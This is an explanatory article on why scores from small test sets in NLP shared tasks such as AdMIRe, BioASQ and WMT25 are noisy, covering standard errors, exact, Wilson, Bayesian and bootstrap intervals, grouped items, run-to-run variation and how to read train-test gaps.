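# Small test sets in shared tasks: noisy scores, and how to tell a harder test set from a weaker system

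## What is being compared when a test score falls below a training score?

A shared task is a research competition in which organisers supply common data and score every team's system in the same way. Natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, has had shared tasks since the 1980s, and they are now widespread. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counted 67 at three major conferences in 2020. Teams develop their systems on training data, which come with the answers. The organisers then score the systems on a held-out test set, whose answers they withhold until scoring ends.

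The test score often comes out lower than the training score. With several thousand test items, that drop would be stable and would need explaining, but with ten or fifteen, an unlucky draw of items may account for all of it. The system may also be weaker than it looked, the test items may be harder, or the answer key may contain mistakes.

### How a shared task runs

Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing Is Caring*, looked at about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and described conventions that had developed without a consistent framework. Shared tasks still follow much the same order of events. The 2027 call for tasks from SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, sets out a typical timetable. Organisers post sample data in July 2026 and training data in September. They must have the test data ready by 1 December, but they keep it private until the evaluation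 opens on 10 January 2027. The evaluation closes by the end of January, and a workshop follows in the summer. The organisers must also check that their annotators agree, write the scoring program, provide a simple baseline system and run a website for submissions.

SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that teams receive the test data during the evaluation period and return their systems' outputs before a deadline. The test data includes the questions but not the answers. POLAR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for one of the 2026 SemEval tasks, say the test answers will be released only after the competition has ended. The evaluation period can be short. WMT (2026), the Conference on Machine Translation, gave teams two weeks.

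The scoring program gives each submission a score, which appears on a public leaderboard. A team that sees its score can adjust the system and try again, so organisers limit the number of attempts. SemEval ran its scoring on the website CodaLab, and its *CodaLab Frequently Asked Questions* set the limit at two per phase. Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 1*, allowed five and let each team put forward its best. Their task, AdMIRe, asks a system to rank five pictures by how well they fit an expression such as "bad apple", which may be literal or idiomatic depending on the sentence.

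### Why the test set is often small

AdMIRe's English picture-ranking data consisted of 70 items for training, 15 for development (the part on which teams tune their systems) and 15 for the test. The numbers are small because each item took a lot of manual work. For each expression, native speakers described four scenes, from strongly figurative to strongly literal, and a fifth, unrelated scene. If they could not think of a suitable scene, they dropped the expression. They also found or wrote two sentences that used the expression, one literally and one as an idiom. An image generator then drew the scenes under human supervision, and people checked the captions. This process produced 100 English expressions, and each one used for the test could not be used for training. Pickard and colleagues accept that the datasets are small and argue that the manual work made them good.

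Expert time limits other tasks in the same way. BioASQ is a yearly competition in answering biomedical questions. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,729 training questions, collected over earlier editions, and 280 new test questions. Each new question needed relevant documents and passages, as well as answers. Each score is based on fewer than 280 questions, because the organisers release them in four batches of 60 or 80 and score each question type separately. The yes/no score for a single batch is based on only 11 to 21 questions.

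When people judge the outputs, the time needed also grows with the number of systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators made 7,740 judgements for English to Italian at an average of 100.7 seconds each, or about 216 hours for one language pair. They rated each passage twice for each of 18 sets of translations, so one more passage would have taken about another hour. The organisers had people judge only half of the test data, and picked the half on which the systems' translations differed most.

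### An example with ten questions

Suppose the organisers of a shared task write a dataset of 60 questions, called items, about a railway timetable. They release 50 with answers as the training split and hold back ten as the test split. A program compares a system's answer to each question with the stored one and gives a point if they match. The automatic score is the share of questions that earn a point. One team's system gets 45 of the 50 training questions right (90%) and six of the ten test questions (60%). The train-test gap, which is the training score minus the test score, is 30 percentage points.

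Somebody now reads the four wrong answers and finds that the system answered "quarter past nine" where the stored answer is "09:15". A human judge would give the point, and the score would rise to 70%. Rating outputs like this is one form of human re-evaluation. Another is to have people solve the ten questions themselves, which gives evidence of how hard the questions are. A third is to check the stored answers against the timetable, which gives evidence of whether the score means anything.

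Organisers who can afford human judges tend to trust them over automatic scores. The WMT organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) from automatic scores while announcing that the human ranking would replace it. One system had come first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges placed it considerably below the best.

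### Two kinds of training score

The 90% in the example could mean two different things. The team may have fitted its system to the 50 training questions, adjusting it until its outputs matched the stored answers. Such a system may have memorised part of what it should have worked out. In the extreme case it is a lookup table, which scores 100% on the training split and close to zero on the test split. Fitting therefore inflates the training score and would produce a train-test gap even between equally difficult splits, so the gap alone cannot show that the test questions are harder.

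The score may instead belong to a solver that had never seen the 50 questions, such as a person who can read a timetable or a prompted model, which is a language model that follows written instructions and has not been fitted to the task's data. Both sets are then equally new to the solver. If it does worse on the ten, they are harder for that solver, unless the gap comes from luck or from faults in the answers or the scoring.

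A team can fit its system to the training split without changing any model parameter, for example by trying 20 wordings of an instruction and keeping the one with the highest training score. Some teams also put worked examples into the prompt, as the best-performing team in AdMIRe did. If those examples come from the training split, the model's score on them is not a score on unseen material. A model may also have been trained on the items before the competition began, if they or close copies were on the web when its developers collected their data. This contamination can affect either split. Kocmi and colleagues chose the most recent texts they could find, including news from February 2025, to make contamination of their test set less likely.

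A team that has already fitted its system can still get a fairer training score through cross-validation. It fits the system on 40 of the 50 questions, scores it on the other ten, and repeats with a different ten until every question has been held out once. The resulting score slightly underestimates the final system, which is fitted on all 50 questions, but this error is much smaller than the one from scoring a system on the questions it was fitted on.

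### A harder set or a harder source

Suppose 20 of the 60 railway questions involve a change of trains, and a careful traveller gets 50% of those right and 90% of the rest. If the organisers draw the ten test questions at random, about three will involve a change on average, but roughly one draw in five will contain five or more. With exactly five, the traveller can expect 70% on the test split and 78% on the training split, where only 15 of the 50 questions involve a change.

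That test split is a harder set, meaning that its particular items are harder for the same solver. The source has not changed. If the same people wrote ten more questions in the same way, those would probably contain the usual three or so, and the traveller's score would recover. A harder source is a way of producing items that are harder on average, however many there are. If a new colleague who favoured Sunday services and replacement buses had written the test questions, the traveller's score would stay low on another hundred from that colleague. Random allocation protects organisers from a harder source but not from a harder set, and the accidental difference in difficulty can be larger when the set is smaller.

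BioASQ 2026 looks more like a case where the source of the questions changed. One part of the competition asks systems to find the relevant passages for each question and scores them from 0 to 1. The best scores in the four batches ranged from 0.084 to 0.106 and averaged about 0.095, compared with 0.244 the year before. Nentidis and colleagues suggest that the drop is connected to the question writers, since 64% of the questions came from experts who had contributed nothing to the training data. An unlucky draw is a poor explanation because it would have had to happen in all four batches. The comparison still has weaknesses, because different systems entered in the two years and the new writers' questions may simply be unlike the ones that systems had trained on. Such questions would hurt a fitted system but might not be harder for a human expert.

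The WMT25 organisers deliberately chose harder source texts for news, speech and social media. They used a model that predicts from a text alone how well systems will translate it, and kept the documents with the highest predicted difficulty. WMT recommends test sets from past years for development, so a team that followed this advice could see its score fall in 2025 even if nothing was wrong with its system.

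### What can produce the gap

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced a similar problem when they built new test sets for two well-known collections of images and found that every system scored lower on them. They split the drop into three parts. The same algebra works for a train-test gap if "long-run score" stands for what the system would score on an endless supply of items from one source:

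training score − test score = (training score − long-run score on the training source) + (long-run score on the training source − long-run score on the test source) + (long-run score on the test source − test score)

The first bracket contains whatever the system gained from fitting, plus chance variation in which training items were drawn. The middle one is the difference between the sources, and the last is chance variation in which test items were drawn. In the railway example, the 30 points might break down as 10 + 5 + 15, or as 25 + 0 + 5. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone, because nobody observes the long-run scores. Recht and colleagues similarly note that a single model gives no clear way to separate the effect of fitting from a change of source.

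Two more possible causes have no separate term in this sum, and they bring the total to five. The first is bad labelling. The equation treats the stored answer as part of the item, so a badly labelled test set looks like a harder one. The second is a difference in scoring rules, since the equation assumes that the same rule applies to both scores.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
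|---|---|
| Chance in the draw | The gap shrinks or changes sign when the same solver attempts more items from the same two sources. |
| A harder source | Solvers that saw neither split do worse on the test items, and keep doing worse on fresh batches. |
| Fitting or contamination | The system drops from training to test, while solvers that saw neither split do not. |
| Wrong labels | People who re-check the stored answers find more errors in the test split than in the training split. |
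| Unequal scoring | The gap closes when one rule and equally complete answer keys apply to both splits. |

Organisers' reports show how easily the last two arise without anyone being careless. In GutBrainIE, a part of BioASQ in which systems extract facts from medical abstracts, experts labelled the whole test set but only some of the training documents. Students or a program labelled the rest. The documents labelled by the program have about 10 labelled relations each, compared with 16 in the test set. A system that learned from them may leave out relations that the experts count, and so lose points on texts that are no harder to read. Who labelled the documents probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the training documents that experts labelled have only about 13 relations each.

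The first published scores for BioASQ's main question-answering task are provisional. Experts later review the systems' outputs and add correct answers, synonyms and relevant documents missing from the original answer key, so until then a system can lose points for a correct answer. The training questions list an average of 10.7 relevant documents each, and the test questions list between 3.4 and 5.3, depending on the batch. That difference may shrink as the experts complete the key, though the new question writers could also account for some of it.

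Outright mistakes happen too. Respondents to the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues complained that annotations changed while teams were training, that evaluation measures changed partway through, and, in one case, that the test data differed from the training data through carelessness.

Several causes can affect the gap at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Contamination widens the gap if it raises the score on the training items and narrows it if it raises the score on the test items. A test set from a harder source could therefore produce no gap if some of its items were already in a model's training data.

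## How far can a score move because the test set is small?

A system's score would change if the test items were drawn again from the same source, even if the system, the labels and the scoring rule stayed the same. For plain accuracy, the number of items and the system's long-run score determine the likely size of that change. The calculation is short, but it assumes that the items are independent and numerous, and small shared tasks often break both assumptions.

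### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a system gets a share p of a source's items right in the long run. If each item scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is p. The average squared score is also p, because squaring 1 or 0 leaves it unchanged. The variance of one item's score is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is p − p², or p(1 − p).

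If the n items are independent, their variances add up, and the number of right answers has variance np(1 − p). The accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

sampling variance = p(1 − p)/n

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so people use the observed score instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. This suits a shared task, since the 15 English expressions in AdMIRe's test set stand in for all the expressions a system might be given.

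| Number of items | Standard error at 50% accuracy | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.9 points | 10.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so organisers need four times as many items to halve it. At 15 items, the error is large enough to change what a reader would think of a system. A system with a long-run accuracy of 80% would get 12 out of 15 right on average. But under the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count, it has about a one in six chance of getting 14 or 15 right, and about the same chance of getting ten or fewer right. So on about a third of such test sets, it would score either 93% and above or 67% and below.

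### Intervals for 12 right out of 15

People usually turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. For 12 right out of 15, the interval is 80% ± 20.2 points, or 59.8% to 100.2%, which goes above the maximum possible score. The same thing happens at 13 and 14 right. At 15 right, the interval has no width, because p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1.

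For a perfect score on 13 items, a test size within the range of BioASQ's yes/no batches, the normal approximation gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. This wrongly implies that 13 correct answers are enough to prove the system never makes a mistake.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson proposed in 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal distribution. For a score of 12 out of 15, the lower end is the long-run accuracy at which the chance of getting 12 or more right is 2.5%. That chance is 9.1% at an accuracy of 60%, 4.2% at 55% and 2.5% at 51.9%. Any lower accuracy would make a result this good too unlikely. The upper end is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 12 or fewer right is 2.5%. That chance is 18.4% at an accuracy of 90%, 3.6% at 95% and 2.5% at 95.7%. The exact interval therefore runs from about 52% to 96%.

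The interval for 13 out of 13 is easier to work out by hand. The upper end is 100%, since no accuracy is too high to produce a perfect score. The lower end is the accuracy at which the chance of 13 right answers in a row is 2.5%. That chance is the accuracy multiplied by itself 13 times, so the lower end is the thirteenth root of 0.025, or 75.3%. A system that gets almost a quarter of all items wrong could therefore still have produced the perfect score by luck.

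Statistical software can compute the ends of the exact interval in one line of code, without trial and error, because they are percentage points of the beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. For 12 out of 15, the lower end is the 2.5% point of Beta(12, 4) and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(13, 3).

The Bayesian method uses the same family of curves but starts from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each long-run accuracy was before the test. The steps are:

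1. Choose the prior. Beta(1, 1) is flat and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.
2. Add the number of right answers to the first number and the number of wrong answers to the second. Twelve right and three wrong turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(13, 4).
3. Read off the points that leave 2.5% of the new curve on either side. For Beta(13, 4) they are 54.4% and 92.7%.

This is the beta-binomial method. Given the flat prior, there is a 95% probability that the long-run accuracy lies between 54.4% and 92.7%. A 95% confidence interval instead gives a guarantee about the procedure, that over many test sets at least 95% of the exact intervals will contain the long-run accuracy.

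| Method | 12 right out of 15 | 13 right out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 59.8% to 100.2% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 51.9% to 95.7% | 75.3% to 100% |
| Wilson | 54.8% to 93.0% | 77.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 54.4% to 92.7% | 76.8% to 99.8% |

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed score. This keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and stops it from shrinking to zero width when a system gets every item right or every item wrong.

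A more informative prior would give a narrower Bayesian interval. Someone who had seen 20 similar systems score around 70% could reasonably choose a prior that peaks there. But someone else could choose a different prior, and with 15 items the choice would matter. When the small set is one topic within a larger test, results from the rest of the test can improve the estimate. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) combine a model's accuracy on a topic with a prediction from its accuracy on other topics, weighting the two separately for each topic. They report much smaller errors than from using the topic's own questions alone. A shared task with only 15 items in total has no other topics to use this way.

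### How often the normal interval misses

Normal intervals are also often too narrow, which is harder to notice than an interval that extends past 100%. For the earlier system with a long-run accuracy of 80%, the normal interval on 15 items contains 80% when the system gets between 9 and 13 right. With 14 right, the interval starts at 80.7%, just above the true value, and with 15 right it also misses. The binomial probability of getting 9 to 13 right is 81%, so a supposed 95% interval fails almost one time in five. The exact interval contains 80% for any count from 9 to 15, which has a probability of 98%.

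Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this by simulation. They drew 100 long-run accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they simulated 200 test sets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then computed several kinds of interval for every set and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy. The normal intervals contained it less often than their stated level at every size. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals (described below) were also below their stated level, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs. The exact intervals were wider than necessary, so they contained the true accuracy more often than stated.

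The simulation favors the Bayesian method somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior. They repeated the experiment with accuracies clustered around 50%, around 83% and around 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small sets, which is less harmful than being too narrow, and they still generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal intervals.

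The failures also occur on real tests. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for language models on the 15 questions in one paper of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. Some normal intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the range of possible scores. The same happened on a 20-question test of whether models can use software tools.

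Miller recommends the normal formula, mostly with tests of thousands of questions in mind, where the choice of method makes little difference. Bowyer and colleagues accept this, but argue that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough for the normal formula, and that the better intervals are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large sets. For a test set of 15 items, there seems to be no reason to use the normal interval.

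### Scores that are not averages

The exact, Wilson and beta-binomial intervals need items that are either right or wrong. The normal interval can also handle partial credit, using a standard error calculated from the observed spread of the item scores, but the overall score still has to be an average over items. Many shared tasks use scores that do not break down into one number per item, and F1 is a common example. Suppose a system has to find the idioms in 15 sentences, seven of which contain one. It marks eight sentences, and six of those are correct. Its precision is the share of marked sentences that are correct (6 of 8), and its recall is the share of idioms that it found (6 of 7). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the number of correct finds divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. Here it is 12/(12 + 2 + 1), or 80%. The six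 sentences that the system correctly left unmarked do not affect F1.

BLEU, a score for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. It adds up those counts over the test set before combining them into a score, so a set's BLEU score is not the average of its sentences' BLEU scores.

The bootstrap gives an interval for any score of this kind:

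1. Draw 15 items at random from the 15 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will turn up twice or more, and on average about a third will not turn up at all.
2. Compute the score on this new set as if it were the real one. For BLEU, that means adding up the word-sequence counts again.
3. Repeat many times. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions.
4. Sort the results and keep the middle 95%.

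*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies resampling to a rank correlation, which measures whether a scoring program puts captions in the same order as people do. Drawing again from the test set is meant to imitate drawing a new test set from the source.

The bootstrap imitates new test sets poorly when the original set is very small, because it can draw only items that are already there. If the test set contains no hard items, neither will any repetition. For a plain accuracy of 12 out of 15, the bootstrap interval runs from 60% to 100%. About 3.5% of the repetitions include none of the three wrong answers, which is enough to put the upper end at 100%, although a system that has made three mistakes cannot have a long-run accuracy of 100%. The normal interval is almost the same. For 13 out of 13, every repetition gives 100%, so the bootstrap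 interval also has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 also contained the true value too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian method that extends the beta-binomial one from two outcomes to four. In the idiom example, the counts are six correct finds, two false alarms, one miss and six sentences rightly left alone. Adding 1 to each count gives 7, 3, 2 and 7, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a version of the beta distribution for several shares that add up to 100%. A program draws a few thousand sets of shares from it, computes F1 for each and keeps the middle 95%. In the simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, though here too the simulated data came from the distribution that the method assumes. BLEU has no comparably simple alternative, so a bootstrap interval for a BLEU score on 15 sentences is best read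 as the minimum uncertainty in the score.

### Items that come in groups

Zhang and colleagues resample whole images in their bootstrap, with all their captions, because captions of the same image are not independent. The same problem arises with questions about one passage, sentences from one article or variants of one puzzle. A single error in interpreting a passage may cause a system to get all the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten questions about ten passages.

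A single number describes how strongly the scores within a group go together. The within-group correlation, ρ, is 0 if items from one group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if all the items in a group always get the same score. Suppose that n items come in equal groups of m, and that one item's score has variance σ². The total score of a group contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ² each, so its variance is mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Adding up the n/m groups and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

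sampling variance = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor on the right is the design effect, a term from survey research. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would measure the score equally well.

For the WMT25 translation test, Kocmi and colleagues aimed for about 9,000 words in each part, split into segments of roughly 100 words. The English literary part had 85 segments, but they came from only two documents, an average of 42.5 segments each. If the correlation within a document is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 41.5 × 0.1 = 5.15, and the 85 segments give about as much precision as 17 independent ones.

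| English part of WMT25 | Segments | Documents | Effective segments if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| News | 94 | 14 | 60 |
| Social media | 91 | 9 | 48 |
| Dialogue | 52 | 26 | 47 |
| Literary | 85 | 2 | 17 |

The last column is calculated as if the documents within each part were equally long. The speech part has fewer segments than the literary part but gives more than three times as much independent evidence, because each segment comes from a different video. More text from the same two literary documents would hardly help, because with ρ at 0.1 the effective number can never exceed 20, however many segments they contain. Even counting them as two documents may overstate the evidence, since they are the first two chapters of one amateur story and presumably share much of their vocabulary. This matters to anyone who takes the result as evidence about literary translation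 in general, though not to someone who only wants to know how well systems translate that story.

The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two tests of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, a typical system had a correlation of only about 0.034 within a project. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates, the correlation was about 0.74 for the model that Qiu tested. WMT25's literary segments would be worth 35 independent ones if the correlation were 0.034, and fewer than three if it were 0.74.

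The literary segments can't provide a reliable estimate of ρ either. Estimating ρ requires measuring how much documents differ from each other, and two documents supply only one difference, which could be large or small by luck. A bootstrap over whole documents does no better. Each resample contains the first document twice, the second twice or one of each, so the 95% interval stretches from one document's average to the other's. If document averages scatter symmetrically around the long-run score, two of them will fall on opposite sides of it only about half the time, and only then will the interval contain it.

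Qiu's results on SWE-bench Verified come close to that. When 40 tasks came from eight projects, 95% intervals from a bootstrap over projects contained the score on all 500 tasks 91% of the time. With four projects the figure fell to 82%, with two to 53%, and with one to zero. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu compared tests of 100 problems each. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals that ignored the grouping stayed at about the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. (The contrast is a little exaggerated, because 100 templates were a large share of all those available, which made the draws more alike.)

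Qiu tested a remedy that takes ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought the intervals' coverage for single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, results from as few as three earlier submissions were enough. Organisers of a yearly shared task could do something similar if past test sets contained more documents.

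When there are many groups, researchers can estimate the correction from the data. Miller describes clustered standard errors, which add the observed products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. The square of their ratio is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Grouping sometimes has a much smaller effect. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

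### Different answers to the same items

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. This variation also moves a score. People often measure it instead of sampling variance because rerunning a model is much easier than writing a new test.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Data noise comes from the draw of items, and prediction noise comes from the model's varying answers to a given item. Their variances add up:

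total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Imagine two systems that both have a long-run accuracy of 80%. The first always gives the same answers, getting 80% of the source's items right and the rest wrong, so its score on the same 15 items never changes. The second has an 80% chance of getting each item right, so its score has a standard error of 10.3 points even when it is rerun on the same 15 items. When each run uses a new set of 15 items, both systems' scores have a standard error of 10.3 points. For right-or-wrong items that a system answers once, √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes both the noise from drawing items and the noise from the system's own randomness. Repeated runs on the same items, though, would make the first system's score look perfectly precise.

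Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for confidence intervals based only on repeated runs. Such intervals would be right only if people cared about those particular tasks and no others, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

Several groups have measured run-to-run variation on tests of different sizes. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran small open models repeatedly on competition maths, including the 30 questions of AIME 2024 and the 40 of AMC 2023, an easier competition. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran 12 combinations of model, settings and supporting software ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last two come from the formulas above.

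| Model and test | Items | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error for new items, one run | Same, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7% | 4.8 points | 8.3 points | 6.9 points |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5% | 3.9 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH500 | 500 | 84.9% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

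On AIME 2024, run-to-run variation makes up about a third of the total variance. Averaging ten runs removes nearly all of that variation, but the standard error only falls from 8.3 points to 6.9 because every run uses the same 30 questions. The MATH500 figure of 0.3 comes from three runs and is not very reliable. Related models in the same experiment had values between 0.1 and 1.9.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME, and their results show that fewer runs can give misleading results. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further training. In the repeated runs, the three Open-RS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they were trained from. The differences were not statistically significant.

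Scores can vary between runs even when they average several attempts per question. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores for unchanged models under three random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, with each score averaged over eight attempts per question. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024. Its average over four competition tests varied much less, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can give quite different results.

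Wang's finding that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise seems to contradict the AIME figures because Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the data noise, and averaging over runs then greatly reduces the noise that remains. Data noise does not cancel this way in a single system's score, or in the gap between its scores on two different sets of items.

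Most models have a temperature setting that controls how random their output is. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next word, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied at least as much at that setting. The order of calculations on the hardware can still change the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the effects build up over a long task. Scores under the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. The temperature can also change what the test measures. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller also advises against using temperature zero, because it may turn a 60% chance of getting a question right into a certain success and a 40% chance into a certain failure. This removes the prediction noise but increases the data noise, because the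 questions now differ more from each other.

Hardware and software move scores too. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters and saw differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds.

The organisers of a shared task usually don't see this run-to-run variation, because they score a file of answers, which gets the same score every time. To measure it, they would have to ask each team for several files from an unchanged system, but teams normally use their few permitted submissions to try out improvements.

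## How does this noise widen the gap between training and test scores?

The training and test splits contain different items, so the gap between their scores is noisier than either score alone. Most of that noise comes from the smaller split.

### The standard error of a gap

When two quantities vary independently, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Take a solver that has seen neither split, with a long-run accuracy of p₁ on the source of the n₁ training items and p₂ on the source of the n₂ test items. Then:

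standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

AdMIRe had 70 English training items and 15 test items. Suppose a solver's long-run accuracy is 75% on both sources, so the true gap is zero. The training score has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25/70, or 0.0027, and the test score has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25/15, or 0.0125. The gap's standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.0152, which is about 12 points. The test split accounts for 82% of the variance. Even with unlimited training items, the standard error would still be 11.2 points.

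A gap of 10 points is 0.81 standard errors. Under the normal distribution, a larger gap in either direction arises by chance about 42% of the time (41% by the exact binomial calculation), and a gap larger than 20 points arises about 10% of the time.

| Training items | Test items | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a gap over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | 12.3 points | 42% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 11.3 | 37% |
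| 42 | 43 | 9.4 | 29% |
| 70 | 70 | 7.3 | 17% |
| 300 | 300 | 3.5 | 0.5% |

All rows assume 75% accuracy on both splits. The third row divides AdMIRe's 85 items almost evenly, which makes the gap less noisy but leaves teams with far fewer items to train on.

Chance can produce a large gap between training and test scores in either direction, but over many pairs of splits the average gap would be close to zero. In the 70 and 15 example, the test score is more than 10 points below the training score about 20% of the time and more than 10 points above it equally often. A small test set can therefore easily explain one large drop, but not lower test scores in most of a long series of unrelated shared tasks, each with its own items.

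There is also an exact check for a particular pair of scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) applied it to competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The check keeps a system's total number of mistakes fixed and calculates how often randomly dividing the items into two sets of the original sizes would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the railway example, the system made nine mistakes on 60 questions, four of them among the ten test questions. If the nine mistakes had been scattered at random, four or more would have landed in the test split only 3.4% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the 30-point gap. The check doesn't show which of the other causes is responsible.

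### Fitting raises the training score

Unlike chance, fitting to the training items tends to push the training score above the test score. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a prompt on the 70 training items and keeps the one with the highest score. All 20 have a long-run accuracy of 75%, and each score has a standard error of 5.2 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, at about 85%. The chosen wording will still average 75% on the test, so the team should expect a gap of about 10 points, even though the test items are no harder and the team has done nothing unusual.

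Training a model on the items can raise the score further, but the amount depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues studied models that score image captions and found that some training sets contained samples from the test sets of related collections. They retrained the models without these duplicates and compared the results on duplicated and unseen test samples. For Pearl, the duplicates raised performance only on the duplicated samples, and the benefit grew with each pass through the training data. For DENEB, the benefit stayed below one point. So there is no standard amount to subtract from a training score to correct for fitting.

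### Choosing the best test submission raises the test score

Many shared tasks let a team submit several times and count its best result. This raises the test score, which narrows or reverses the gap.

Suppose a team makes five submissions, each with a long-run accuracy of 75%, on 15 test items. Each score has a standard error of 11.2 points. Measure the errors in standard errors, and let Φ(z) be the chance that a normally distributed error is below z. If the errors are independent, the largest of the five is below z only when all five are, which has probability Φ(z)⁵. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and averaging over it gives:

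expected maximum = ∫ z × 5φ(z)Φ(z)⁴ dz ≈ 1.163

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The best submission therefore scores about 1.163 × 11.2, or 13 points, above its long-run accuracy. The exact binomial figure is slightly lower, at 12.3 points, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. On average the team would report 87% even though none of its systems is better than 75%. If its training score is 75%, matching its long-run accuracy, its test score will usually be higher.

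A team's submissions tend to be variants of one system, which reduces the expected gain from picking the highest score. Some test items happen to be easy or hard for all the variants, and the error they cause is the same for every submission, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. If r is the correlation between two submissions' scores over repeated draws of items, the part of the error that differs between submissions has a standard deviation √(1 − r) times the full standard error of a score, and the expected gain is multiplied by the same factor.

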